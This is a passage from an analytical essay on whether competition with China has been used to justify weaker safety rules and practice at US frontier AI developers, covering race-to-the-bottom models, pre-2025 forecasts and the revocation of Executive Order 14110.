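# Competition with China as a justification for weaker safety practice at frontier AI developers

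## The argument and how to test its effect

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence, and since 2017 American officials, executives and advisers have often described the two countries as competitors in a race. That description supports the China argument, which is that governments or companies should drop, weaken or delay a safety rule or practice because the rule or practice would help China overtake the United States in AI. Before 2025, many people who worried about AI risk predicted that this argument would be used to excuse weaker safety practice at the leading American companies. Others expected that competition would not weaken safety practice there. Both predictions can be checked against eight episodes, from President Trump's revocation of the 2023 executive order on AI in January 2025 to the calls of September 2026 to slow development.

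Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Researchers who had left OpenAI, alarmed at its pace, founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Google makes the Gemini models, and Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok. Meta, the parent company of Facebook, became known in AI for Llama, a family of models that anyone could download and run. The Chinese developer that comes up repeatedly is DeepSeek, whose R1 model of January 2025 prompted new calls for deregulation in the United States.

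### The premises

The China argument has three premises: safety measures take time, lost time shrinks the lead (the number of months by which the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones), and a Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the measures prevent. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the legal scholar Abiri (2025) adds the condition that the lead has to last. If a rival can close the gap within months whatever the leader does, the leader gains very little by giving up safety.

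How much time a safety measure takes is a factual question, and the answer depends on the measure. A licensing requirement could delay a model's release for months. A system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, takes some staff time. Tests that run alongside other launch work may not delay release at all. Even a delayed release may not slow development, because the developer already has the model and can use it to build the next one.

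Abiri, drawing on work by the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, reports that a mandatory security assessment in China delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by roughly six months, though most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The delay is evidence against the belief, often paired with the argument, that Chinese developers face no rules. Beijing has required security assessments for public generative AI services since 2023. These assessments take time, but they are a poor match for American tests of dangerous capabilities because they also enforce political content rules.

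Abiri goes further and argues that good regulation need not slow anyone down, but his evidence for this is weaker. The American drug regulator cut its median review time from 26.6 months to about 9.9, and a British scheme for testing financial products under supervision shortened authorisation by 40 percent. These regulators sped up their own procedures, but that doesn't show that a reviewed product reaches the market as early as an unreviewed one, which is the comparison that matters for the China argument. Abiri also concedes that the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, raised the industry's costs by more than $50 billion a year.

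How much a delay shrinks the American lead is also a factual question. Suppose the lead is *L* months and a safety measure delays American developers by *d* months. The lead falls to *L* − *d* only if Chinese developers keep their old pace. But they learn from American models, through published research, leaked parameters and researchers who change employers. If each month of American delay also delays Chinese developers by some fraction *f* of a month, the lead shrinks by *d*(1 − *f*) months. Nobody has a good estimate of *f*. The more someone believes that Chinese developers follow American ones rather than innovate independently, the higher they will set *f* and the less they will worry about a month of testing.

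Figures on the size of the lead do not settle the matter either. According to Stanford University's AI Index, which Abiri cites, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. Chatbot Arena is a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 points to 0.3 during 2024. Abiri concludes that no lead lasts long enough to justify the sacrifice. A supporter of the China argument can conclude from the same figures that the United States has no time to spare. The figures are also old, and a gap in votes or test scores cannot be converted directly into months of lead.

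Comparing the harms involves both factual questions and value judgements. The factual questions are how likely an unsafe model is to cause a disaster and what the Chinese government would do with a lead. The value judgement is how to rank the bad outcomes. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen ranked a rival's victory above any accident or misuse when he wrote, in an essay against AI safety regulation, that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". Two people could agree on every probability and still rank the outcomes differently.

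All the premises have to hold for the same safety measure at the same time. They might hold for a two-year licensing process but not for a published test report, so "safety slows us down" is too broad a claim to assess. Whether the argument is sound is also a separate question from whether it influences decisions, and the eight episodes are evidence about its influence.

### How the argument developed up to 2024

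The American fear of losing dates from 20 July 2017, when China's State Council published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan. Chinese AI was to match the most advanced in the world by 2020, and some of it was to lead by 2025. By 2030 China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017), with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. American readers gave less attention to other passages, in which the State Council admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. The plan also called for AI that was "safe, reliable, and controllable", and set 2025 as the date for a first set of AI laws and the ability to carry out security assessments.

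Within a year, an American executive was using the rivalry to argue against regulation. On 10 April 2018, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to two Senate committees after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of up to 87 million users. Asked what kind of regulation would not help, he said that companies should obtain special consent for features like face recognition, but that American firms had to be free to innovate, "or else we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors", according to VentureBeat's *Mark Zuckerberg is betting AI will address Facebook’s biggest problems*. His private notes for the hearing, according to Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points*, included a similar argument about antitrust: breaking up Facebook "strengthens Chinese companies".

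The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, later summarised the face recognition remark as a warning that consent requirements would put American firms behind. That summary is harsher than the remark itself, in which he also endorsed consent. Still, the same basic argument was being made about privacy and company size some years before legislators took up frontier AI safety.

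The argument did not always succeed. The AI Now Institute traces the same reasoning through the antitrust debates of the next three years, when Facebook's Sheryl Sandberg said that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies and an industry lobby group attacked competition bills as a danger to national security. In July 2021 President Biden signed an executive order on competition that rejected this reasoning outright and stated that the right response to foreign monopolies was more competition at home.

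By then the rivalry had official standing. In a 2018 defence bill, Congress had created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, with members chosen by legislators and cabinet secretaries. The commission delivered its final report in March 2021. NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* stated that "America is not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". The Washington Times (2021) quoted the central judgement that China was "an AI peer in many areas" and that its ambition to take the lead within a decade should be taken seriously. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, a critical history in an online publication on AI policy, lists the main recommendations as more federal research funding, a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter export controls on chipmaking machines.

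In October 2022 the Biden administration acted on the last of these by restricting China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. Transformer reports that the controls came partly from a belief that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) would gain irreversible dominance. This is about as strong as the fear of China gets, but the administration did not use it to argue for less safety. It tried to preserve the American lead by slowing China down, and a year later it issued an executive order that placed safety duties on American developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, likewise warned that China could surpass the United States economically and militarily, and asked for tighter export controls. Talk of China is therefore a poor marker of the China argument, which requires using China as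 a reason for less safety.

In 2024, California's legislature was considering SB 1047, a bill to make companies test frontier models for safety before release. A campaign website that received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

### Use, effect, and the difference between rules and practice

The pessimists predicted that people would use the China argument against safety and that it would work, leaving safety weaker than it would otherwise have been. A quotation is enough to show the first part, and the record up to 2024 already contains several. Showing the second part requires a comparison with what would have happened if nobody had mentioned China.

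Mentioning China helps win support in American politics, whatever the speaker's real motive. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer, "Attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". If she is right, officials and lobbyists will cite China to justify decisions they want for other reasons, and even many such quotations will be weak evidence that competition with China influenced those decisions.

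"Weaker safety" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to rules or to practice. A safety rule is a law, order or government programme that requires or invites developers to limit harm from their models. Safety practice is what developers actually do: testing, safeguards, security, publication of results, and delay when these fall short. Either can weaken without the other. If a government repeals a rule, every developer may still keep its existing practice because it fears lawsuits, faces pressure from customers or staff, or believes the practice is right. A developer may also cut its tests even if no law has changed.

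Zuckerberg's testimony contains an early example of the gap. Senator Maria Cantwell asked him whether the United States should apply European privacy rules. According to the transcript in CNN's *Lawmakers Grill Facebook CEO On Massive Data Scandal* (2018), he replied that Facebook was already extending the European consent controls to the whole world and would do so "regardless of what the regulatory outcome is". By his account, American users would get the practice without the rule. But this was a chief executive's promise under questioning, which a company can withdraw whenever it likes. Losing a rule can matter even when practice stays the same for now, mainly because nothing then prevents the company from cutting back later.

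### Four questions for each case

1. Did the decision-maker cite China? The words have to come from someone with the power to decide, and they have to connect China with the safety measure. A lobbyist's letter does not count, and neither does a general phrase about American leadership.
2. Did the argument precede the decision? If the decision-maker had already promised or drafted the change before anyone raised China, the argument is a justification after the fact.
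3. Would the decision-maker probably have done the same anyway? Here a yes counts against the China argument. The useful evidence is comparative: whether the same people removed similar rules in fields where China hardly matters, and whether ideology, cost or a domestic rival would have been reason enough.
4. Did any developer's testing, safeguards or publication change? System cards and safety frameworks, the written policies in which developers set out which dangers they test for and which safeguards they then require, allow a before-and-after comparison. They show only what companies choose to publish, so a quiet cut in internal testing could escape notice.

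The third question is the hardest to answer, and the evidence will usually support no answer stronger than "probably". When a decision has several causes, each sufficient on its own, the China argument may have influenced the people involved without changing the result. A "no" to the first question is not conclusive either, because people can act on reasons they never state.

An invented case illustrates these questions. A federal department runs a programme in which developers submit each new model for thirty days of government tests before release. A new secretary takes over in January. The previous autumn, she had promised to end every programme that makes companies wait for approval, in banking and food as well as AI, and had not mentioned China. In March her staff draft an order to close the testing programme, giving cost and federal overreach as the reasons. In May a Chinese company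 releases an impressive model. In June the secretary signs the order and tells reporters that America cannot stand still for thirty days while China runs. Two developers, Alder and Birch, continue to test each model for four weeks, keep their safeguards and publish system cards as detailed as before.

The case passes the first question because the secretary cited China, and a newspaper could fairly report that she scrapped AI testing to beat China. It fails the second because the promise and the draft both came before she mentioned China, the third because she also closed the banking and food programmes, and the fourth because Alder and Birch changed nothing. The pessimists were right that someone would use the argument, but the case doesn't support their view of its effect.

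Different facts would change the conclusion. Suppose the March draft had renewed the programme, and the secretary reversed course in June because of the Chinese model. Then the China argument probably led to the loss of a safety rule, though it still didn't weaken safety practice. Or suppose the facts stay as they were until July, when Birch cuts its tests from four weeks to one because, according to an internal message, Alder is about to launch. Safety practice is now weaker, but the rival Birch feared is American. The repeal may still have contributed, because Birch had little to gain by finishing its own tests early while the government's thirty days were in force.

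## Forecasts made before 2025

Most early warnings about an AI race came from philosophers and AI researchers who wanted to know how teams' caution changes when several of them try to build the same powerful system first. These warnings did not single out China because the question was the same whatever the teams' nationality.

### Warnings about any rival and warnings about China

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a race dynamic in which a project fears that another will overtake it, so it moves faster and spends less on keeping its own system under control. The projects could belong to companies or governments. Three years later, researchers meeting at Asilomar in California agreed on a list of AI principles, including Race Avoidance, which asked development teams to "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". Conn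 (2017), in *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?*, explained the worry behind this principle in terms of commercial competition, where whoever makes a breakthrough first takes the money, the prestige and the market power.

China entered the discussion within months of its 2017 development plan. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written that November, cited China's goals for global leadership as one sign of a strategic shift, along with competition between industry groups for scarce researchers. It warned that a race could encourage "corner-cutting on safety and governance", and that merely describing AI development as a race could do the same. If this is right, American developers could cut corners because they believed China was racing, even if it wasn't. Of the early warnings, this one comes closest to forecasting that competition with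 China would be used to justify weaker safety practice, because it covers governance as well as safety and treats talk of a race as a cause of corner-cutting.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI, described how a race to the bottom between AI companies would start. One company gets ahead by spending less on safety, security and the study of social effects, which gives its rivals a reason to cut their spending too. In the worst case, this continues until winning is barely worthwhile. They argued that drug companies, which also gain a lot from reaching the market early, haven't done this because regulators, courts and customers make an unsafe drug expensive for its maker. AI companies, they said, faced weaker versions of all these pressures.

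Askell and colleagues presented their work as an analysis of pessimistic scenarios and declined to offer predictions, because being first is not always an advantage. A company that enters later can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, so companies in such a market have less reason to hurry. Citing Askell and colleagues as having foreseen the events of 2025 and 2026 therefore overstates what they claimed.

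Other writers applied the reasoning to states. The draft paper *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) drew on an earlier argument by the analysts Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn that a new military capability is most dangerous just after it appears, while operators are still learning how it fails. Intense competition gives a state a reason to deploy before that period ends. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside expected competition to push both armed forces and companies into deploying unsafe systems and handing decisions over to them.

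Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, addressed people who already feared AI. Many of them reasoned that if somebody was going to build a machine able to seize control of the world, a careful group had better build one first. Grace asked why they gave so little thought to stopping anyone from building such machines. The dangerous builder in her opening argument is an unnamed "someone". She only partly fits among the pessimists, because she thought the danger was real but doubted that competition left anyone without a choice. In May 2023 she published the essay "AI is not an arms race" in *Time*.

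The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, helped organise an open letter in March 2023 that asked all developers to pause the training of their largest models for six months, but none did. That September he told the *Guardian* that company leaders had privately wanted a pause but felt trapped in a race to the bottom with other companies, and that no company could pause alone. In an October 2024 essay, *The Hopium Wars*, he turned to competition with China and attacked the proposal that democracies should race to build powerful AI before Beijing does. He called such a contest a suicide race because neither side knew how to control what it was trying to build, and both would lose if either succeeded.

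*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) still warns that an American effort to reach superintelligence first risks a race to the bottom on both safety practices and their regulation. It adds that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had modeled the argument mathematically a year before Bostrom's book appeared. In the model, each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster.

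*μ* measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is large, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The last parameter, enmity (*e*), measures how much a team minds a rival's victory. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

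Suppose that no team knows anybody's capability, including its own, and that all have chosen the same safety level *s*. One team considers lowering its level by a small amount *ε*:

1. Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*.
2. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s*·*e* to the team, because the two outcomes differ by *e* and either project succeeds only with probability *s*. The cut therefore gains the team *ε*·*s*·*e*/*μ*.
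3. The cut also adds a risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway. Equal teams each win one race in *n*, so this costs *ε*/*n*.
4. The team has no reason to move in either direction when the gain equals the cost, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*n*·*e*).

If the formula gives more than 1, every team chooses complete safety. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

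When *μ* = 1, four teams with an enmity of 0.25 choose *s* = 1/(4 × 0.25) = 1, so there is no disaster. If four more teams join, *s* falls to 1/(8 × 0.25) = 0.5, and the first AI has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. Doubling enmity to 0.5 while keeping four teams also reduces *s* to 0.5.

Four teams with an enmity of 0.5 settle at a safety level of 0.5. At a level of 0.6, a team that cuts safety by 0.01 gains 0.01 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.003 and loses 0.01/4 = 0.0025, so it cuts. At 0.4, the team would gain only 0.002 from the same cut and still lose 0.0025, so it does better to add safety.

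Because *n* and *e* appear only as a product, adding domestic rivals lowers safety in the same way as increasing hostility toward a foreign one. An observer who saw only the decline in safety could not tell which had caused it, and so could neither blame China nor clear it of blame.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that a team feels the same enmity towards every rival, which poorly describes an American company with several domestic competitors and one feared group abroad. They did not work out the case of uneven enmity, but the first step of their algebra still applies. If all teams start from the same safety level, a team that cuts corners takes victories from each rival equally, so its temptation to do so depends on its average enmity. Suppose an American team has an enmity of 0.25 towards two American rivals and 1 towards a Chinese one. The average is 0.5, twice what it would be if the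 third rival were American too. With six American rivals and one Chinese, the average falls to about 0.36, and the Chinese team accounts for less of the temptation. This is only the first step, since the Chinese team would have different enmities and would settle at a different safety level.

Information changes the results in a way that surprised the three authors. For *μ* = 1 and *e* = 0.5, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

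| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Risk is lowest when teams don't know their own or their rivals' capabilities, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a reason to skimp on safety. Adding teams usually raises the risk, but lowers it when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. At *μ* = 5 and *e* = 0.5, for example, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to about 1.3 percent with five. Only weak teams skimp on safety in that setting, and the winner of a large field is seldom weak. The model therefore doesn't support a general rule that competition makes AI less safe.

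The model's limits matter for the eight episodes. It describes a race with a single finish, whereas developers release a new AI model every few months and can change their practice each time. *To regulate or not* (2019) describes a race in many rounds, with a small benefit for the fastest team in each and a far larger prize at the end, though there too a team may have to skip safety steps to go faster. Armstrong and colleagues also leave out customers, courts and regulators, testing that makes a product more reliable, and rivals who learn from one another's research. They assume that precautions always slow a team down. They acknowledged that the model could be refined, for example by including uneven enmity and uncertain capabilities. The model shows how careful people could end up taking risks that none of them would take alone, but it doesn't establish whether Google, OpenAI or Anthropic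 would do so.

### Why others expected safety to survive

The oldest reason for optimism is that customers don't want dangerous products. Askell and colleagues described this mechanism but doubted it would be enough. Buyers who can tell which product is safer will pay more for it or refuse the alternative. A public failure damages the maker's reputation and may bring lawsuits and new regulation. A company that expects to stay in business for decades should therefore spend on safety out of self-interest.

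Customer demand can protect safety only if buyers can judge it and would themselves suffer the harm. Few buyers can judge the safety of a large AI model. A bank that uses an AI assistant will pay for one that doesn't lose its records, but it has much less reason to pay for tests of whether a stranger could use the same model to design a pathogen. Customer demand could therefore keep products reliable while tests for catastrophic harm shrink, so a forecast that "safety" would survive is ambiguous unless it distinguishes between the two.

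Askell and colleagues also gave a formula that shows what customers, courts and trust can do. Two companies each choose to develop responsibly or not. Let *a* be the payoff to a company when both are responsible, *b* when only it is, *c* when only its rival is, and *d* when neither is. If the company gives its rival a probability *p* of acting responsibly, it should do so itself when

*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*b* > *p*·*c* + (1 − *p*)·*d*.

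With invented payoffs of *a* = 4, *b* = 0, *c* = 5 and *d* = 1, the company should cut corners whatever it believes about its rival. If customers and courts punish a company that cuts corners alone, so that *c* falls from 5 to 3, responsible development becomes the better choice whenever *p* is above one half. Even with this punishment, each company still has to trust the other enough. A pessimist and an optimist could accept this inequality and disagree only about the numbers. Both would agree that close competition makes things worse, because it raises the reward for getting ahead of a careful rival.

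When Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, it said that if other frontier developers adopted the approach, the result might be a "race to the top", in which companies compete to solve safety problems. OpenAI published a framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. That same month, 16 companies gave governments meeting in Seoul written promises to produce such frameworks. These were encouraging early signs, but publishing a policy is easier than following it when it requires a developer to hold back a model that its rivals are about to match.

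OpenAI had made a stronger promise in 2018, which Askell and colleagues quoted. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". In the race model's terms, OpenAI promised zero enmity towards such a project. But OpenAI would decide which projects qualified, and it is hard to imagine it choosing a Chinese one.

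Another group thought that racing China could protect safety if the United States got far enough ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He expected AI to become decisive for military power and wanted an enormous build-up of computing and energy to beat China. But he also argued that the United States could use part of a healthy lead to get safety right, and that a close race would leave no such margin. Amodei's essay of the same year, *Machines of Loving Grace*, proposed a related plan. As Transformer describes it, allied countries would scale up quickly, restrict their rivals' access to chips, and offer authoritarian states a share of the economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies.

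Tegmark called this plan a suicide race, but the pessimists' own model partly supports it. Armstrong and colleagues find that when every team knows every other team's capability, the leading team chooses a safety level of *Δ*/*e*, where *Δ* is its lead over the second team and *e* is the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.25 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.5. To draw level, the second team would have to drop its safety level to 0.25, which gives it an expected payoff of 0.25. Staying behind is worth the same, because the leader's project succeeds half the time and the second team values that success at 0.5. The second team therefore gains nothing by cutting safety to catch up. If the lead doubles, the leader chooses complete safety.

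But *Δ* is the distance to the nearest rival of any nationality. A one-year lead over the best Chinese developer doesn't give OpenAI a year for testing if Anthropic or Google is a month behind. Aschenbrenner's argument works for a country that acts as one team, and he expected the US government to take charge of AI development within a few years. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, likewise recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, as Rendall and colleagues note.

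How such a merger affects safety depends on how it changes enmity. In the earlier case where nobody knows any team's capability, four teams with an enmity of 0.5 have a safety level of 0.5. If three American teams merge and face one Chinese team, the number of teams falls to two and safety rises to 1. If the merger also turns a commercial contest into a struggle for national survival and enmity rises to 1, safety returns to 0.5. Aschenbrenner's supporters tend to stress the benefit of having fewer teams, while his critics tend to stress the rise in enmity.

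### Doubts about the race itself

Some analysts questioned the premise that the United States and China were in a race. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington defence think tank, predicted an AI arms race but considered a two-way contest between them unlikely. It expected many countries to compete over many applications, because AI is a general-purpose technology whose civilian and military uses are hard to separate. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) went further, arguing that the idea of an arms race misrepresents the risks of AI and creates new ones.

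Paul Scharre, a former American soldier at the same think tank, developed the point in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), arguing that military competition in AI did not meet the usual definition of an arms race. He also warned, in a view close to that of Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, that belief in an arms race could lead competitors to cut corners on testing and deploy unsafe systems. Chatham House (2023), the British foreign policy institute, likewise disputed the assumption that AI development is a race among states. It warned that the further a policy's assumptions are from the facts, the more likely the policy is to do harm.

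In June 2023, Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, three researchers who study China's AI industry, argued in *Foreign Affairs* that regulating AI would not set the United States back in its competition with China, because Chinese language models were well behind American ones and Chinese developers depended on foreign research and chips. They also pointed out that Beijing was regulating its own companies. A 2024 opinion piece in Responsible Statecraft, *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, cites Toner as concluding that a "groundless sense of anxiety" should not determine American regulation.

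Part of their case depended on the size of the gap between American and Chinese models. If Chinese models caught up, the claim that the United States could regulate without giving China the lead would be weaker, though China's dependence on American research would still support it. They forecast only that rules would not give China the lead. It doesn't follow that legislators would believe them, or that companies would keep testing without rules.

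### The China argument in use

Four days after the *Foreign Affairs* article, Marc Andreessen published *Why AI Will Save the World*, in which he called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI. The essay is an early use of the China argument against AI safety in particular. He argued that American companies should build AI as fast and aggressively as they could to keep China from winning.

Read literally, Andreessen's ranking implies an enmity above 1, where a disaster is preferable to a rival's success. Armstrong and colleagues left such cases out of their model. But Andreessen also dismissed the idea that AI might kill everyone as a basic confusion about what AI is, so he may have thought a disaster too unlikely to justify precautions. Someone with that view would oppose most safety rules even without competition from China.

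Andreessen was confident that the China argument worked. According to Responsible Statecraft, he said that policymakers in Washington who favoured AI regulation changed their tone when he brought up China, and began to say that "we need to beat the Chinese". The journalist Shakeel Hashim told the magazine that experienced lobbyists kept talking about China "because it works". Both remarks are plausible, but neither is good evidence. Andreessen had an interest in appearing persuasive, and he described conversations rather than votes. Hashim inferred that the argument worked because lobbyists kept using it, but lobbyists also repeat arguments that fail.

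Business groups had used similar language before. According to the AI Now Institute, a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce objected to a federal privacy bill in 2022, arguing that the country was in a global race with China over AI. In a later podcast episode on Chinese AI, the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for more careful technology, described "What about China?" as a standard objection to regulation.

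Responsible Statecraft reports that Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, ruled out Republican support for any meaningful AI regulation, to preserve American technological dominance. Here a decision-maker did refuse safety rules, but his party is generally wary of regulation and might have refused them without a foreign rival. Preserving dominance is also a less specific reason than competing with China.

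The same article contains the best example of weaker practice from before 2025, and it does not involve China. Jan Leike, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, resigned in May 2024, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had not received the resources it had been promised. The magazine blamed commercial pressure to stay at the forefront, which suggests competition at home. Leike was part of the conflict he described, but he knew the work firsthand, so his account is better evidence about practice than most of what either camp had offered. The best examples of the China argument from this period concerned rules.

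### What events could refute

Many of these claims were conditional or undated, so almost any outcome could seem to confirm them. The versions below are stricter than most of the originals so that the claims can be tested against the events of 2025 and 2026.

The pessimists' claims:

1. **The China argument changes rules.** Officials will cite China when they drop, weaken or delay safety rules, and at least some of those decisions would otherwise have gone the other way. The claim fails if other causes would have produced every one of those decisions.
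2. **Competition weakens practice.** As the race tightens, frontier developers will shorten their tests, publish less about them or relax their safeguards. The claim fails if practice holds steady or improves at most of these companies. A single careless developer isn't enough to confirm it.
3. **Cuts spread.** When one developer lowers its standards, others will follow and give its conduct as a reason, or write into their policies that they may do so. The claim fails if rivals keep their standards after a visible cut elsewhere.
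4. **No developer will slow down alone.** No company will delay a model or stop training for the sake of safety while its rivals carry on. One clear exception refutes this, provided that the delay costs the company something, that no law requires it and that no rival has agreed to match it. A launch that slips because the product isn't ready doesn't count.

The optimists' claims:

1. **Customers punish carelessness.** A developer with visibly weaker safety practice will lose business and correct itself. The claim fails if such a developer keeps growing as fast as its rivals without changing anything.
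2. **Good practice spreads.** When one developer adopts a stricter safeguard or test, its main rivals will do the same within about a year, and they will keep to it when it becomes expensive. The claim fails if they ignore the example, or if the company that set it later retreats.
3. **A lead buys safety.** While the United States is comfortably ahead of China, its developers or its government will give up some of that time for testing and safeguards. The claim fails if the lead is large and nobody spends any of it. If the lead is small, the claim goes untested.
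4. **Safety rules do not hand China the lead.** Where an American safety rule takes effect, the best American models will stay ahead. The claim fails if Chinese developers overtake them and the delay that the rule caused is a large part of the reason. Only a rule that demands real work from developers can test it, because a rule that merely asks them to publish what they already write would leave the lead unchanged whoever was right.

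## The revocation of the 2023 AI executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which covered many subjects besides frontier models. Its main demand on frontier developers was in section 4.2, where Biden directed the Secretary of Commerce to make them report to the government on their most powerful models (Federal Register, 2023).

### What developers had to report

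The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a law of 1950 under which the president can demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. Biden applied it to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. A company building one had to report on:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against sophisticated attackers;
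- who owned and held the model's weights (its trained parameters), and how the company guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done about them.

Until federal testing standards existed, the third item had to include any tests of whether the model could copy itself, influence events, find and exploit software flaws, or help people make biological weapons. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' locations and computing power.

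The duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, until the Commerce Department set other limits.

Section 4.2 of the order required companies to report the results of tests they had conducted, but it did not require them to run a test, pass one, or get permission to train or release a model. A developer that had never tested its model for biological weapons risks could have complied by reporting that it had not. The order therefore took up staff time and reduced developers' secrecy somewhat, but it gave them no reason to delay a launch.

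### How far the duty was in force

The Commerce Department sent the companies a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said companies would have to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model", as quoted in the Stanford Emerging Technology Review. Days later the White House said that developers "now must share" this information, according to Government Executive's *Agencies are on track with AI executive order deadlines, White House says* (2024). By the order's first anniversary, companies had reported test results, training plans and computing clusters, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024), though the department did not name the companies.

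In September 2024, the department proposed a rule to make the survey a regular requirement, published in the Federal Register as *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, companies would report the large training runs they planned for the next six months. The department would then send them questions, and they would have 30 days to answer. It estimated that compliance would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, or about the work of two and a half full-time employees. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds, because 10^26 operations was more than the computing behind "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the number to rise as developers trained larger models.

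The department cited foreign competition as a reason for the safety rule. It said that armed forces and their suppliers around the world were adopting AI, so American suppliers would need these models "to remain internationally competitive", and the government had to know that the models were reliable and secure.

Biden left office in January 2025, before the department issued a final version. By then developers had a general duty to report and had answered one survey, but the quarterly system was still a draft.

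### The promise to repeal it

Soon after Biden signed the order, Trump began signaling that he would scrap it, according to Fortune (2024). The Washington Times (2024) reported that at a rally in Iowa in December 2023, he promised to cancel it on his first day back in office and to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens".

The Republican Party (2024) included the promise in its election platform of 8 July 2024. The party called the order "dangerous" and justified repeal on the grounds that it "hinders AI Innovation" and "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas on the development of this technology". The passage, quoted in full in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, does not name any foreign country. Grant points out in *Trump Will Champion AI as Top Economic Priority* that the passage is in the platform's chapter on the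 economy.

Some opponents objected to Biden's method for reasons that didn't depend on competition with China. Adam Thierer, a technology analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thought that the White House should not make AI law "by executive decree". Some Republicans in Congress argued that the Defense Production Act was never meant for collecting this kind of information.

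China did come up in the wider debate before R1. During the 2024 campaign, the Washington Examiner reported that critics of the order thought it put American dominance over rivals like China at risk. In March 2024 Senator Ted Cruz and former senator Phil Gramm warned in a newspaper article that Biden's regulation "could deny America global leadership in AI", as the law firm Davis Polk's *Trump administration signals support for domestic AI development* (2025) recounts. Marc Andreessen had been making the China argument in public since June 2023. Trump may well have heard this argument from such people, and his running mate, JD Vance, had ties to Silicon Valley figures who wanted less AI regulation.

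But none of these critics could revoke the order, and Donald Trump, who did, gave other reasons in public. The Republican platform's complaint that it "Hinders AI Innovation" might include a fear of China, but a party that dislikes regulation would say the same about almost any rule. The China argument may have made repeal more attractive to some Republicans, though there is little sign that they needed it.

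### The revocation and the order that followed

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). That order opens with complaints about diversity programmes and open borders. It cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, according to the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*.

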